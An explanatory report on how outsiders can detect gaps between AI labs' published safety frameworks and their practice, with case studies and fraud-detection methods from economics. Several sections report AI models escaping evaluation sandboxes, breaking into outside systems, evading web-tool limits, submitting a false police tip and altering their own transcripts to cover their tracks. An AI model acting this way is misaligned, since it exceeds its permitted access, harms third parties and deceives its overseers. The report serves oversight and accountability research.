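# Detecting hidden gaps between what AI labs say about safety and what they do

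## What do AI labs promise about safety, and what counts as a gap?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI lab sets out which dangers it tests its models for and what it must do before it trains, uses or releases them. These policies cover very large dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. The leading US labs promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to keep and follow such policies. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework.

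The labs wrote these policies themselves, and they mostly judge their own compliance, which almost nobody else is in a position to do. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who carry out a framework know far more than everyone else, including the lab's own board, most of its employees, customers, governments and rival labs. This makes it hard for an outsider to find out whether a lab kept its rules, especially when someone inside would prefer to keep that hidden.

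### From training to release

Training changes a model gradually, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints of one model can behave differently because training continued between them, so a test result for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and labs tie the results to thresholds. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, a statement from September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A lab whose model crosses a threshold has to add safeguards that make harm less likely, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on the files and networks the model can reach.

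A release gate is a rule that a model may not be released until specified tests and approvals are complete. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and reports the results of its capability and safety tests.

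Lab staff typically use a model before the public does, and this internal use carries its own risks. At OpenAI, a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The lab publishes the system card later, when it releases the model to the public.

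### Keeping a promise versus making a good one

A compliance review is an outside check on whether a lab follows its own framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the lab applies it, would keep the risks acceptable. People often confuse the two, but a lab can pass one and fail the other.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These grades measure only what the labs wrote down. A lab could score 8% because it made very few promises, yet keep all of them. Stelling and colleagues also warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice, so a lab could score well while ignoring its own framework.

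A new Californian law required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic met the requirement with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Brittney Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that an auditor who checked the separate document would probably find the company compliant, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on this issue, and her account of the company's motive is her own interpretation. Whatever the motive, a lab can pass a compliance review more easily if it promises less.

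Labs also rewrite their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, and in August OpenAI was rewriting its rulebook, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Critics may criticize a new version as inadequate, but a lab deviates from its policy only when it does not do what that policy required. A reviewer therefore has to establish first which version was in force at the time.

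### Loose readings, lapses and concealment

Suppose a lab has a rule that it won't release a model until staff have run the required tests on the final checkpoint and a named executive has approved the results. No lab uses exactly these words, but the rule resembles those in real frameworks, and it will serve as the running example.

Suppose a lab's rule requires twelve tests on the "final" model. Staff run all twelve, then engineers briefly train the model again to improve its tone. The lab releases the result without retesting, arguing that the tested checkpoint was final in every important respect. The lab has interpreted a vague promise loosely, but it hasn't hidden anything, because an auditor who opens the file can see both checkpoints and dispute what "final" means. OpenAI had a similar dispute with its critics in February 2026, when it defended its safeguards for the coding model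 GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework's wording ambiguous.

Suppose instead that an engineer in a hurry forgets the twelfth test and the executive signs without noticing. This is an honest lapse. The file has only eleven of the twelve results, and an auditor who counts them will find it.

In another case, the twelfth test goes badly, so someone files a better result from an older checkpoint under the new checkpoint's name and gets the signature. This is a concealed deviation, meaning that insiders have taken deliberate steps to stop anyone from finding it. Of these cases, it is the only one that would get past an auditor who trusts the documents, because the file has twelve results and a signature in the right order.

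The boundaries between loose readings, lapses and concealment can blur. A lapse becomes concealment if someone notices a forgotten test three weeks after release and backdates a result. An outsider who finds a log missing may not be able to tell whether someone was careless or deleted it on purpose. The distinction still matters for method because the remedies differ. More precise wording prevents most loose readings, and ordinary diligence catches most lapses. To detect concealment, an auditor needs evidence that was outside the control of the people hiding the gap.

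### Turning a sentence into something checkable

A reviewer first needs to know what to look for, which is rarely clear from a sentence of policy. Homewood and colleagues consider three ways to handle this.

The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as pass or fail. This is easy to explain to outsiders, but the reviewer has to decide what a phrase like "solicit external feedback" requires. A reviewer can also grade the maturity of the lab's processes on a five-level scale. The usual target is level three, which means the lab has fully defined the process and follows it consistently. This works well for broad commitments, such as forecasting when models will reach a threshold, but poorly for requirements that a model must meet before release, because a lab with an excellent process can still skip one test on one model, and that model may be the dangerous one.

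The remaining option is a control framework, and it is the most useful one for finding deviations. A control is a concrete step whose performance somebody can check, such as a signed approval. The method runs as follows:

1. List the commitments in the safety framework.
2. For each commitment, state the objectives, meaning the outcomes that must hold if the lab is to achieve it.
3. For each objective, identify controls that the lab already has, or design new ones, and put them into operation.
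4. Have the reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective and report deviations and uncertainties.

Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) accurate after deployment. Under it they list five controls, each marked yes or no: two team members are assigned to monitor the safety case, the engineer on call has an escalation protocol, a system sorts user feedback, the lab reviews its threat model every quarter, and the lab holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

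The rubric is only an illustration, but it shows a weakness in the method, since a lab can tick all five boxes with a safety case that is wrong. An escalation protocol might be a document nobody has opened since it was written. The quarterly review is better because each one should leave a dated record, though a review can be perfunctory. In this scheme, the lab or a firm it hires also writes the controls, so a strict-sounding commitment can quietly become a lenient checklist before the reviewer arrives. Homewood and colleagues add that the work is expensive and that rigid controls may become outdated as risks change.

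Here is the same treatment for the standing example.

| Control | What the reviewer asks to see |
|---|---|
| The lab fixes a list of required tests before testing starts | The dated list |
| Engineers record which checkpoint is final | The checkpoint's identifier, in both the training records and the release system |
| Every test on the list has a result from that checkpoint | Test logs with the same identifier |
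| A named executive approves the results | A signature dated after the last result |
| The model goes out only after approval | The time of release |

The extra round of training now shows up as a mismatch between identifiers, so nobody needs to debate what "final" means. The forgotten test shows up as a gap in the logs. The lab still has to define "release", including whether giving the model to its own staff counts. But the old result filed under a new name passes all five checks, because the lab makes and keeps every record in the right-hand column.

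### Clauses a lab can break, and clauses it can't

Some promises can't go in a table like that because nothing would count as breaking them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could consult nobody for ten years and still comply. It also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable points, such as the release of an updated model. The standing example applies to that same situation, and the wording doesn't require OpenAI to do anything.

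Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI makes firm commitments to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to the framework and to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. An outsider who knows that an update took place can check whether the changelog was published on time.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use soft wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to determine whether they kept their commitments. They acknowledge that such wording may be sensible given how uncertain the technology is. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with conditional ones, so that a lab would name the circumstances in which it must consult outside experts and could decide for itself in all others.

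OpenAI made new safety promises in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. That July, its models had escaped isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model now passes through research, internal use and external release, and that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards must precede each move to the next stage. A reviewer can partly check this by picking any model and asking for a safety review dated before staff first used it outside the isolated environment. It is harder to check whether the review was any good, and the Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions itself but is not guaranteed to.

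The firmest promise sets a time limit. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. If the system itself fails, it also cuts off the output. A reviewer could check the time limit by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

But the 35-second limit starts only once the decision is made, so a lab could meet it even if people took hours to decide. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a flaw in a network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that.

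The promise to disclose safety failures matters most for hidden gaps, but it is looser than the promise to investigate them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not harm followed, and will disclose it externally where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree. A reviewer could therefore check that an investigation took place, but would struggle to show that a decision not to publish broke the promise.

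Some statements are not yet promises, so a lab cannot break them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Which promises the law enforces

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). According to the National Law Review, the framework must cover internal use of the developer's most advanced models, the developer must review it every year, and the law protects employees who report violations. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear,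 according to Stelling and colleagues, but a developer presumably cannot violate a clause that says only what it "may" do.

Whether a broken commitment also violates the law depends on which document the law covers. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. When it published that framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. The November commitments came in yet another statement. If OpenAI took two minutes to halt a job, it would break a public commitment, but on the face of it SB 53's penalty for departing from one's own framework would not apply unless the governance framework contained the same commitment. Anthropic's two documents raise the same problem.

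New York's RAISE Act likewise requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and under agreed amendments, its duties start on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, the White House called for federal legislation to override state AI laws, which would threaten both this act and California's.

The AI Act is the binding law in the European Union. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers can choose to follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and must then follow that framework. The public may see less than the regulator does. OpenAI, for example, describes its governance framework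 as the publicly available summary of the one it keeps for the Code.

Gallagher objects that these laws leave verification to the companies, with no independent body to establish whether a lab followed its framework. Regulators can act on a violation once they know about it. Outsiders get even less information about models used internally. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records an amendment that removed risk assessments of these models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

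## Which gaps have come to light, and how were they found?

No independent body checks whether labs keep their safety commitments, so gaps have come to light haphazardly. Campaigners compare a lab's framework with what it published about a model, and labs search their own logs. Occasionally an employee talks to a reporter, or the target of an attack by a model notices it. Many of the best-known incidents do not clearly show such a gap, because a model can misbehave in testing without the lab breaking a promise.

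### Reading the promise beside the system card

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company wrote that it was treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time and "activating the associated safeguards". At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for protection against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project compared the system card with the framework and claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those protections. Nolan (2026) reported the claim on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

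OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view, and that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

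The breach remains an allegation. California's Attorney General, who could enforce SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree about what one sentence means. OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had published its interpretation of that sentence before it had a model for which it needed that interpretation.

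In September, the Midas Project made the broader claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, that it would assess each new model for risks of cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) contained no tiers. The earliest alleged violation was about three months old when the group made its claim public.

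OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explains how its practices align with regulation. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that this rating cannot replace the missing tier because the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

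Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but showing that OpenAI broke the law is harder because staff may have assigned tiers without publishing them. In that case, the dispute would be about what OpenAI had to publish. If nobody assigned any, OpenAI skipped part of its own risk assessment, which is a more serious failure. Readers can't tell from the system cards which happened, but a reviewer with access could find out by asking for the dated assessments.

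Gallagher gives two more examples, both from the Midas Project's monitoring. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and outsiders can't check evaluations that Google didn't publish.

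The other example involves a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Nobody seems to dispute the score, so the alleged breach depends on whether the rule had an unwritten exception. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. Readers can't tell from the published score whether that was a coincidence or xAI trained the model until it passed.

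xAI also published that framework six months after its own deadline. This is a small deviation, but two public dates are enough to establish it.

### Scoring labs from public documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned eight commitments that companies made in 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

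The study is good evidence of what companies disclose but weak evidence of what they do. A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never describes would get the same score as a company with none. A company can also earn points by describing a practice that its staff have abandoned.

The framework grades from Stelling and colleagues are less direct evidence of conduct, since they rate the promises themselves. But their detailed results show why comparisons like the Midas Project's work only for some promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

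Labs can also drop old promises. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest commitments, made in 2023, to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it trained models that reached the third. Obsolete later added a further response from Anthropic and a clarification. Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but where few people would look. Stelling and colleagues warn that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a weakened promise.

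Anthropic made its larger change openly, in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave pressure within the company as one reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But it is relevant to hidden gaps because a lab decides in private whether a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders usually see only the conclusion.

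None of these comparisons would expose the falsified result in the running example, because the system card would show all twelve tests. Comparing public documents catches contradictions that labs leave visible, and these mostly come from loose interpretation or carelessness.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported about themselves

Anthropic published the plainest admission of a deviation in October 2024, when it announced a revised Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it had sometimes failed to follow the policy to the letter in the first year. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and the company had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. It also said that standard techniques might have slightly improved the models' performance in some evaluations. This matters more than the delay, because a test that underestimates a model can wrongly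 place it below a threshold. Anthropic judged that none of this posed much risk. These were honest lapses, but outsiders had only the company's word that the list was complete.

In 2026 Anthropic had to correct a different kind of list. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All three happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

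Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases:

1. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents.
2. In August, staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models. They noticed a set with internet access that the scan had missed.
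3. They searched that set and found one more incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system.
4. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those.
5. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. The initial scan missed it because the relevant transcripts were not among the 141,000 it covered. Staff found the missing set while preparing material for an outsider, before the outsider had examined it. The wider search gives much stronger assurance of completeness, but it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge what other Claude models had done.

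Anthropic's further report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less severe behavior: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check most of the cases.

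One case can be checked against statements by the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it submitted a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

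Anthropic admits what happened, and the police records independently confirm it. It is less clear that Anthropic broke a promise. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's explanation that staff had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The instructions were badly written, but that is different from departing from the safety framework. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

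Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another scan, of recent evaluations of unreleased models. The company found faulty configurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden external resources. The second finding applies only to evaluations that Anthropic ran inside its own sandbox tooling, the software that isolates a model from other systems.

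OpenAI has also reported on itself. In September 2026 it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior, according to Fortune.

### Running models with safeguards off

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, made a more general charge at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan said that running models with cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name any. He also suggested that the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how the labs themselves have used the model.

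The labs have conceded part of this. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models lacked the public versions' monitoring and filters during its own incidents, and it calls the absence of cyber safeguards standard for such evaluations. The practice makes sense because testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything. But the tests then depend heavily on isolation, which failed at both companies.

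These admissions concern tests, while Chan was describing internal models more broadly. His wider claim remains an allegation, and he did not tie it to a particular promise. Letting staff use a model without safeguards for months would deviate from a framework that promises those safeguards for internal use, but not from one that requires them only at public release.

Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to "cover their tracks" by modifying their reasoning transcripts. A reviewer may therefore be reading falsified records even when every employee is honest. Investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable".

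### Victims, the state and an insider

OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of those agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. It is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices under consumer protection and public nuisance law (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026).

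OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about this, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state describes this admission accurately, OpenAI has confirmed that those incidents happened, but a court has yet to decide whether it broke its own policies.

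The figure of 80 emerged from an investigation by California, which has the power to subpoena companies. California says OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. This is one party's account of a legal fight, and companies often resist broad subpoenas for ordinary reasons. If the account is right, California knows roughly how many incidents there were but cannot examine most of them.

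An insider revealed an early case. In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India, inside its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first said the tests had used no OpenAI model, but the company reportedly confirmed Kokotajlo's account after the article appeared. It took about a year and a half for the public to find out. This is the closest of these cases to concealment because Microsoft skipped a required approval and then denied it, although the spokesman may have been misinformed.

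### The cases by channel of discovery

The table includes incidents that may not be deviations, since they also show how information gets out. The outside-reviewer entry is an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

| Channel | Case | Time before it came out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comparison | GPT-5.3-Codex released without misalignment safeguards | About a week | Alleged; OpenAI disputes the reading |
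| Public comparison | No risk tiers for three OpenAI releases | Up to three months | Absence established; breach alleged |
| Public comparison | Gemini 3 Deep Think updated without new published evaluations | About a week | Alleged; Google says it ran more tests |
| Public comparison | Grok Code Fast 1 released above xAI's limit for lying | Not known | Score undisputed; xAI says the limit did not apply |
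| Self-disclosure | Anthropic's late and imperfect evaluations | Up to a year | Admitted deviation |
| Self-disclosure, helped by preparation for an outside reviewer | Claude's access to outside systems | About seven months for the January case | Admitted incident |
| Self-disclosure | False tip to the Philadelphia police | 81 days | Admitted incident; police records confirm it |
| Self-disclosure | Cyber tests run with safeguards off | Not known | Admitted for tests; alleged for wider internal use |
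| Insider, through a journalist | GPT-4 tested in India without approval | About 18 months | Denied, then reportedly confirmed |
| Journalist | Anthropic's dropped ASL-4 commitment | Not known | Change documented; breach alleged |
| Outside reviewer | Claude Mythos 5's behavior in UK government testing | Not known | Reported incident |
| Victim, then state investigation | OpenAI's loss of control of its agents | Days for Hugging Face | Incidents admitted; policy breach alleged |

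Public comparison and self-disclosure account for eight of the twelve rows. These channels can work, but we can't tell from the table how often they do. The number of cases that surface depends on how many deviations there are and how likely each one is to come out. Even if all twelve rows were true deviations, they would fit equally well with 24 deviations of which half come to light or 600 of which one in fifty does.

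The cases are also not a random sample. OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often, partly because they publish reports of their own failures and detailed documents that critics can check. A lab that published almost nothing would barely appear, however badly it behaved. What investigators look for matters too. The Midas Project, for example, looks for contradictions in public documents, so it finds that kind of gap.

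The bias is worst for concealed deviations. In most known cases, the evidence was already public, the lab chose to release it, or someone outside the lab had a copy. People who falsify a test result try to prevent all three, so even a long list of known cases could include very few falsified results.

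## How much concealed misconduct goes undetected in other fields?

Economists who study fraud have the same problem as anyone who counts known deviations at AI labs. They see only the cases that came to light, and that number is the product of two others:

observed cases = true cases × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all true cases that somebody discovers. Many combinations of detection rate and total number of cases would produce the same number of known cases, so counting the known cases more carefully doesn't reveal the detection rate. To estimate it, a researcher needs some further fact, such as an event that changed how hard people looked for misconduct without changing how much there was to find.

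Official statistics rarely show how much misconduct goes undetected. The US government does not measure corporate crime rates, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review. The article therefore uses three indirect measures: banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumer complaints, and whistleblower complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. All three rose over a decade. But complaints can rise because firms behave worse or because people become more willing to complain, so these measures, like a count of known cases, can't show whether misconduct itself increased.

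The detection rate also depends on who is looking for the misconduct. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, used internal records from several large multinational firms and found that the firms confirmed more than two cases of misconduct per week on average. Public enforcement data would suggest one case per firm every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. The internal rate is more than 450 times higher. Many of the internal cases were presumably too small to interest a prosecutor, so this ratio greatly overstates how much serious crime stays hidden. Still, a firm can know about a great deal of its own misconduct that outsiders never learn of.

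### Arthur Andersen's former clients

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including the energy company Enron. Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the companies' existing accounts. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched the same companies for similar fraud.

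Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treat this as a natural experiment. Scrutiny rose sharply for one group of companies and much less for the rest, while the frauds in question had already begun. Their method runs as follows:

1. Take US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and separate the 353 that Andersen audited in 2001 from the 2,404 that it did not.
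2. Count only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so no manager could have behaved better in anticipation.
3. Work out the share of companies in each group whose fraud came to light.
4. Divide the share for the other companies by the share for Andersen's former clients. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the result is the normal detection rate.
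5. Divide the share of companies with known fraud in normal times by the normal detection rate, to estimate the share that committed fraud.

They repeated the comparison with four measures of misconduct. The counts below are calculated from their published totals and ratios. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already issued.

| Measure | Andersen's former clients | Other companies | Normal detection rate |
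|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 of 353 (2.0%) | 14 of 2,404 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because a suspicious new auditor can find bad accounting but is unlikely to find, say, a secret price-fixing agreement with a competitor. They pool those two rows to get their best estimate of the normal detection rate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

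In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that come out, gives 10.2%, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. So about one large company in ten was committing securities fraud at any time, and two in three of these frauds stayed hidden.

### How far to trust the one-third

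The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients cheated about as often as everyone else's. Andersen's conviction is little reason to doubt this, since it was for obstruction of justice and the Supreme Court later overturned it unanimously. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for the years before the collapse, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also reran the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The detection ratio was then close to 1 for restatements and SEC releases, as it should be if the groups were alike. For shareholder lawsuits it was 0.63, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1, but with only 53 cases the test was weak.

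Another of their checks is less reassuring. When Dyck and colleagues leave out communication and transport companies, the detection rate for fraud exposed by auditors doubles from 0.29 to 0.59, because the estimate depends on only seven cases. The restatement figure stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they drop, so the overall finding depends mostly on restatements. But restatements are the measure least like fraud, and Dyck and colleagues don't count them as fraud. The lawsuits, too, are only allegations, because companies settle such cases before a court rules on intent.

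The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, which it surely didn't. By one estimate the paper cites, about a quarter of clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 60% of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be 0.20 instead of 0.33, and the share of companies committing fraud would be 17% instead of 10%. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited, which narrows the gap between the two groups. Both errors make the normal detection rate look higher than it was, so one third is better read as an upper limit than as a midpoint.

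The estimate has also changed over time. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft, put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. The published version cites two results from other methods. A survey of 169 chief financial officers implied that 18% of firms misrepresent their performance, and in one model 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. The model covers a broader and often milder kind of misconduct, which explains some of the difference. Still, credible estimates of the detection rate for "corporate fraud" range from 6% to 52%, depending on the definition and the method.

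### Learning from inspectors who find different amounts

Few industries give researchers an event like the collapse of Andersen to study, but most inspection systems have some inspectors who are better than others at finding violations. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) describes a way to use those differences to estimate how many violations go undetected.

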